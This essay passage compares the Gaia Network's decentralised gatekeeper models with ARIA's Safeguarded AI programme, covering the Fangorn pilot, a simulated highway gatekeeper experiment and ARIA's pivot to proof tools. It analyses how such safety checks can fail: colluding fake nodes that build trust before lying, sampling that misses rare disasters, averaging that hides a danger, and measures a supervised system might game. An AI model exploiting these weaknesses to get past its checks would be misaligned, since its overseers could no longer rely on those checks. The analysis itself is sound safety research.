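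Each part assumes what the other is supposed to provide. A network that began with mostly false content could fit both statements and never improve, because its nodes might reject true reports for disagreeing with the rest. Outside data can correct this. In the maize example, a single trial favoured the good prior over the wrong one by 13.2 nats, a factor of about half a million. Nodes that can run such trials will soon correct a bad start, but nobody can run one in advance to learn how a far more capable AI system will behave.

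Shared errors are a different problem, because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose each farm's estimate has its own error with a standard deviation of 5, and a satellite that all the farms use adds a common error with a standard deviation of 3. The average over n farms then has a standard deviation of

√(5²/n + 3²)

For 100 farms this is 3.04, but a node that assumes all the errors are independent would calculate 0.58. With 10,000 farms the true figure only falls to 3.00, while the node would calculate 0.06. The extra farms greatly reduce the calculated uncertainty but hardly improve accuracy. Weighing the harvest on some of the farms would improve the estimate more than adding thousands of farms that rely on the same satellite.

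Coordinated fakes can also all lie in the same direction, which adds bias rather than "noise". If 20 honest nodes report a yield gain of 15 and 80 fake ones report 30, an equally weighted pool gives 27. The fakes can endorse one another, or report honestly for years to earn trust before they lie. The permanent record helps because a node that identifies the fakes can drop them and recover the 15, but this doesn't undo decisions already based on the 27. A farmer might lose a season that way, but a gatekeeper that had approved a catastrophic plan could not correct the mistake afterwards.

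A reader of *Gaia Network*, the LessWrong copy of the primer, asked how the project would deal with bad actors. Someone, evidently Leventov, replied that collusion detection and trust modelling don't simply follow from the basic design, and that developing them is "a research bet, not a 100% certainty". They added that the network would need traditional governance for a very long time, if not forever.

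Kaufmann and Leventov themselves raise the danger of models that exclude the right hypothesis. Bayesian updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicts the data, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A model that is too simple implicitly assigns zero to many hypotheses, even though few modellers do so explicitly. For example, if a maize model allows only a straight-line effect of rainfall, it will treat flooded harvests as random error, and no amount of data will make it show that moderate rain helps the crop and floods kill it.

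Their remedy is to build models that compare and choose between other models. Competition should help too, since another node can publish a model with a curve in it and score better. But somebody has to think of the curve first, and the floods have to happen before the scores differ. OAA is just as exposed to possibilities nobody has imagined, but it assigns some of its modellers to look for them, whereas on the Gaia Network somebody would have to expect a profit from looking.

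### How incremental to be

Leventov calls the plan to build the Gaia Network "still top-down-ish". He would have start-ups build useful products independently, without a common protocol. Once they were large enough to benefit from one another's predictions, they would have a reason to adopt a common protocol, since it would save them from arranging each exchange separately. Kaufmann's company, by contrast, built links between farms into its prototype from the beginning.

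Both orders have a drawback. Kaufmann's requires the first users to join a nearly empty network. Leventov's allows companies to grow large on private data, and they may end up like the closed measurement firms that Kaufmann complains about. Because advanced AI may arrive soon, Leventov also wants top-down work to proceed in parallel and eventually join up with the bottom-up work. This leaves more room for davidad's approach than the joint proposal, which calls the bottom-up recipe "the only way" to reach OAA's goals.

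davidad gave feedback on a draft of the proposal but doesn't appear to have answered it in public. In March 2024, davidad added a note to his 2022 post calling it largely outdated by his programme thesis at ARIA.

The longest public argument about whether anyone would use the network was between Leventov and Covarrubias. Covarrubias, who had spent about two hours on the two Gaia posts, objected that the plan required changing how people do science and persuading businesses to adopt a complicated system, all before advanced AI arrived. Covarrubias added that most scientists barely know Bayesian methods and that the network would offer them least at the start. Leventov was "in complete agreement" that the plan was unlikely to succeed and that people were unlikely to adopt the network. Kaufmann's primer says that today's technology can implement everything it describes, but Leventov said the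 network wasn't feasible unless AI tools did most of the work.

Leventov argued that OAA needs such tools even more and has no plausible plan for fitting into the existing economy, so a sceptic should doubt it more than Gaia. Covarrubias did doubt it more, but added that OAA was less specific and therefore harder to judge. Leventov also predicted that once enough AI agents plan with explicit world models, the gains from sharing will be so large that something like Gaia will emerge "pretty much 'by default'". Covarrubias thought this prediction relied on many hidden premises, and that a convincing minimal product could address the doubt.

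## What each side has built and tested

When Covarrubias suggested that a small product might settle the matter, Kaufmann already had one. In the first half of 2023, his company, Digital Gaia, built Fangorn, a prototype of the Gaia Network for farming and conservation, and ran a pilot with outside partners. Kaufmann later helped test gatekeepers on simulated cars. Meanwhile, ARIA backed a programme based on davidad's ideas with £59 million, then changed the programme's direction twice in six months.

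### Fangorn

The main partner in the pilot was Savimbo, an organisation that manages several community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. A Fangorn node is a Gaia agent for one plot of land. According to *Gaia Network*, the node picks a model and data that suit the plot, estimates the model's parameters, predicts the state of the land and, if the model allows, recommends what to do. It also sends its estimates to other nodes.

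Digital Gaia drafted the models in conversation with GPT-4, which condensed expert advice, scientific papers and field reports into a layered model written as a program. The program combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to assess how well each project had done and would probably do. Investors, donors and buyers of carbon credits could use these assessments to decide what to fund.

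Kaufmann says the pilot validated the first two steps of the growth plan: the first farmers benefit immediately, and their results improve the estimates for those who join later. Kaufmann also says that users kept calling to ask for a finished version, which is some evidence for the first step. Testing the second would require comparing predictions for the same plots with and without estimates from other plots, and *Gaia Network* gives no figures for such a comparison.

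Kaufmann doesn't consider the unfinished trust models and free-energy economy crucial for a small, controlled trial, which seems reasonable when the partners know one another. But a project that reports its own results to possible funders has a reason to exaggerate, and satellites are much better at detecting a felled forest than an inflated figure for soil carbon. The trust models were supposed to address this problem, so a pilot without them doesn't test whether a buyer could rely on a stranger's assessment. Money then ran short, and by the end of 2023 Fangorn was still not ready for regular use.

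### Measuring the risk of a plan

The next test was a simulation of self-driving cars with gatekeepers that could make them drive more carefully. Walters, Kaufmann, Justice Sefas and Thomas Kopinski published it in February 2025. Walters, a physicist, had joined Kaufmann and Leventov in 2024 through a programme that brings new researchers into AI safety projects.

Their measure of risk starts from expected free energy, which extends variational free energy from past data to future plans. Walters and colleagues write it approximately as

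EFE ≈ −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[D_KL(q(x|o) ‖ q(x|π))]

Here π is the plan, and q is the forecast of hidden states x and observable outcomes o if the car follows that plan. The distribution p̃ gives higher probability to outcomes that stakeholders prefer, so the first term is high when q gives high probability to outcomes they dislike. The second term measures how much the system would learn about the hidden states from the outcomes. Subtracting it favors informative plans.

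That credit makes sense in research but not on a motorway. For safety-critical work, Walters and colleagues suggest a variant called the free energy of the future, which reverses the sign and so favours plans with few surprises. Cumulative risk exposure (CRE) adds up either version over the coming steps:

CRE = Σ_k γ^k G_{t+k}

G_{t+k} is the risk k steps from now, and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight.

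The formula p̃(L) = e^(−βL)/Z turns a loss L, which is higher for worse outcomes, into preferences. Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly the stakeholders prefer lower losses. Suppose the loss ranges from 0 to 10 and the stakeholders call the best outcome 1,000 times as desirable as the worst. Then β is ln(1000)/10, or about 0.69. The gatekeeper has access to p̃ but the system it supervises does not, which should make the measure harder to game.

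### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

The simulated road carried 24 vehicles, 12 of which were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively. The other 12, called "egos", could drive in either a "Hotshot" style, which tailgates and pushes into gaps, or a "Defensive" style, which keeps its distance. Both styles follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. Walters and colleagues put gatekeepers on 4 or all 12 of the egos, and any ego without one stayed in Hotshot. They ran each set-up 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps per run. For comparison, they also ran the simulation with all the egos in Hotshot throughout, and with all of them in Defensive.

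Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged the loss. Crashing, straying from a target speed and closing in fast on nearby cars all raised the loss. Each gatekeeper then replaced its own average with the average for its neighbourhood, so a car might slow down because of the risk to others. The researchers set the risk threshold at 2 by hand. To stop cars from switching back and forth between driving styles, a gatekeeper changed to Defensive only above 2.2 and back to Hotshot only below 1.8.

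Hotshot cars kept closer to the target speed than Defensive cars but crashed far more often, and their average loss was higher. With gatekeepers on all 12 egos, crashes stayed near the Defensive level for the first half of the run and then rose above it. Around step 25, the gatekeeper cars had a clearly lower loss than either comparison group because they were nearly as fast as Hotshot cars and nearly as careful as Defensive ones. With gatekeepers on 4 egos, crashes were only slightly below the Hotshot level.

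A mixture of styles can therefore beat either style alone, at least for a while. It is less clear how much of the gain came from switching at the right moments. Between 10% and 40% of the egos were in Defensive mode for most of the run, and the researchers didn't compare them with cars that switch at random for the same share of the time. They also claim that gatekeepers make the system significantly safer even when few cars have them. The crash results only weakly support this, because the effect was slight and the four cars whose crashes they tracked appear to have been the four with gatekeepers.

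The experiment tested very little of the Gaia Network. The gatekeepers could observe the traffic fully, and they had the simulator itself to predict it with, so nobody had to learn a world model or decide whose model to trust. They shared risk scores, but no knowledge about how traffic behaves. Walters and colleagues also assumed that the loss described the stakeholders' preferences correctly, and on these grounds they dropped the uncertainty terms. That leaves

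CRE = Σ_k γ^k E[L_{t+k}]

This is ordinary discounted expected loss, as they acknowledge, and a planner could use it without the concept of free energy. They expect the full measure to be useful in later experiments where the gatekeepers can't observe everything.

The averages would also worry davidad. If a plan leads to disaster in one future out of 1,000, a sample of 128 futures will miss the disaster about 88% of the time. Averaging over neighbours can hide a danger that a gatekeeper has found. Suppose one car computes a risk of 5 and three cars around it compute 1. The average is 2, which is below 2.2, so the car in danger stays in Hotshot.

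In July 2025, ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, an entry on a German research wiki, still listed a protocol for safe communication between models as something Walters and Kopinski's group would establish. No 2026 results from Gaia Lab, the Gaia Consortium or Primordia (Kaufmann's company at the time of the driving paper) appear to be public.

### What ARIA set out to do

davidad's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's founding thesis, turned the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) into a procedure for one application at a time, such as controlling an electricity grid. As in OAA, nobody would deploy the controller until a program had checked a proof that it was safe. davidad calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper, although most of its work happens before deployment, unlike that of the gatekeepers on the simulated highway.

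One option in the thesis resembles the highway experiment. The system has a main controller and a backup, and before each action a verifier must show that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The check at the previous step has already shown that the backup can recover, as far as the model is right. In the highway experiment, the gatekeeper switched to the Defensive style when an average crossed a hand-set threshold, and that style also had crashes.

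The thesis also gives an example of a specification, which fills a gap in davidad's earlier list of safety problems. It limits the probability that anyone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing:

P(someone is harmed with the AI but not without it) < 1/10,000

This limit is precise, but it may be far too strict for a large system. A traffic controller might cut a city's accidents from 100 a year to 10. Because the controller changes who is on which road at what moment, most of the remaining ten would happen to people who would otherwise have been fine, so it would almost certainly break the limit in its first year. Stakeholders could choose a different rule, but they would then have to decide which harms to trade for which benefits, a decision the simple prohibition was supposed to spare them.

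For the first demonstrations, davidad wanted problems that scientists already understand and can measure, where the difficulty is the number of interacting parts. The suggestions included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Success on these problems would be little evidence that people can model fields where scientists still disagree.

The larger, political aim was to get rival AI developers to agree to use powerful AI only inside such safeguards. davidad reasoned that they might agree if the restricted period would last less than 15 years and safeguarded AI would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. A good demonstration would help persuade them of both points.

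ARIA divided the work into mathematical languages and software, machine learning, and applications. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's list of funded projects, includes 22 theory projects. Their teams are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Nine application teams joined in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now working with industrial partners on tools to get more drugs delivered on time.

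### The cancelled award

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning part to a single organisation, along with £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. In its June call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the agency asked for a UK non-profit with first-rate security, a board bound to serve humanity at large, and at least £3.6 million from other funders. The conditions were strict because the work, if it succeeded, could also make AI easier to misuse.

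ARIA stopped the selection before choosing a team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, davidad explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would probably arrive "by default". davidad had told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

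This reason is sound for proof search, because the proof checker removes the need to trust the model that found a proof. It is less convincing for drafting world models and specifications, which the checker doesn't verify. ARIA also gave up the secure, independent institution that the call had described, and better models from frontier companies won't replace it on their own.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applied projects for systems such as power grids, though it let the existing projects finish. The agency explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the plan had relied on a hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available, and that progress had since falsified this hypothesis. A safe way of using powerful AI protects people much less if anyone can get the same AI without the safeguards.

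ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that by the end of April 2026 davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. davidad stayed on as technical adviser.

### Cybersecurity first

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. The agency had originally offered £14.2 million for building the software and its interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society, starting with its software, harder to damage.

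The central tool is a database designed for many AI agents working in parallel. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text, and keep a record of every branch and dead end. The database could require a proof with each new entry, so that any theorem in it would be true if the checker is sound and its axioms are true. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions.

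For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, Ammann looks to certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like the energy of a ball rolling around in a bowl. If one can show that the energy always falls until the ball reaches the bottom, the ball must settle there, and nobody has to calculate its path. An AI system can learn a candidate function, and a checker can then confirm that it always falls. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on composing such functions by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two of the funded theorists. Composition matters for a grid, where one would like to build a proof for the whole from proofs about the parts.

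The work required has long been the main obstacle to verifying software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to Ammann (2026) in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI has begun to reduce that work. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

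The zlib proof also shows how much depends on the specification. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy the same statement without compressing anything. This omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in a specification for a power grid would be much harder to find. Ammann agrees that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A rolling call for more projects remains open. According to the call's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints and a separate red team attacks what they build. The red team is useful because a successful attack on a verified program can expose a bad assumption in the proof.

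Software is also an easier place to start than the world OAA was meant to cover. The code determines most of what a program does, so it already supplies much of the world model the verifier needs. If the eight projects succeed, they will support davidad's hypothesis that AI can make proof search fast enough. They will provide much less evidence that people can model the relevant parts of the world or that they can specify catastrophe well enough to rule it out, the two hypotheses critics doubted most.

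### Closer to Kaufmann, for different reasons

Ammann expects the most important applications to come from a "growing ecosystem" of researchers, start-ups and companies that build on the tools after the programme ends. This sounds much like Kaufmann and Leventov's aim of creating a small set of building blocks and making them attractive for others to use.

But ARIA didn't adopt their argument. Its stated reasons are that AI improved faster than expected and that an international agreement now looks less likely to come in time. Neither reason concerns whether a central project can gather enough knowledge, or whether people need to profit from contributing. Private companies did supply much of what ARIA had planned to pay for, but by training large general models, not by trading estimates between small ones.

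The two projects also test contributions differently. On the Gaia Network, a model would gain weight by predicting well, whereas ARIA's tools would accept a claim once a machine had checked its proof. Ammann seems to recognise that a proof can't show whether a model fits the world. According to the new thesis, verification of climate, epidemic and ecosystem models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Somebody would still have to compare those models with data, which Kaufmann's network was designed to do.

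The two sides also differ in funding. ARIA pays its teams from public funds and chooses the first targets itself, so it can back shared infrastructure that no single customer would buy. But the programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists how to maintain the free tools after that as an open question.
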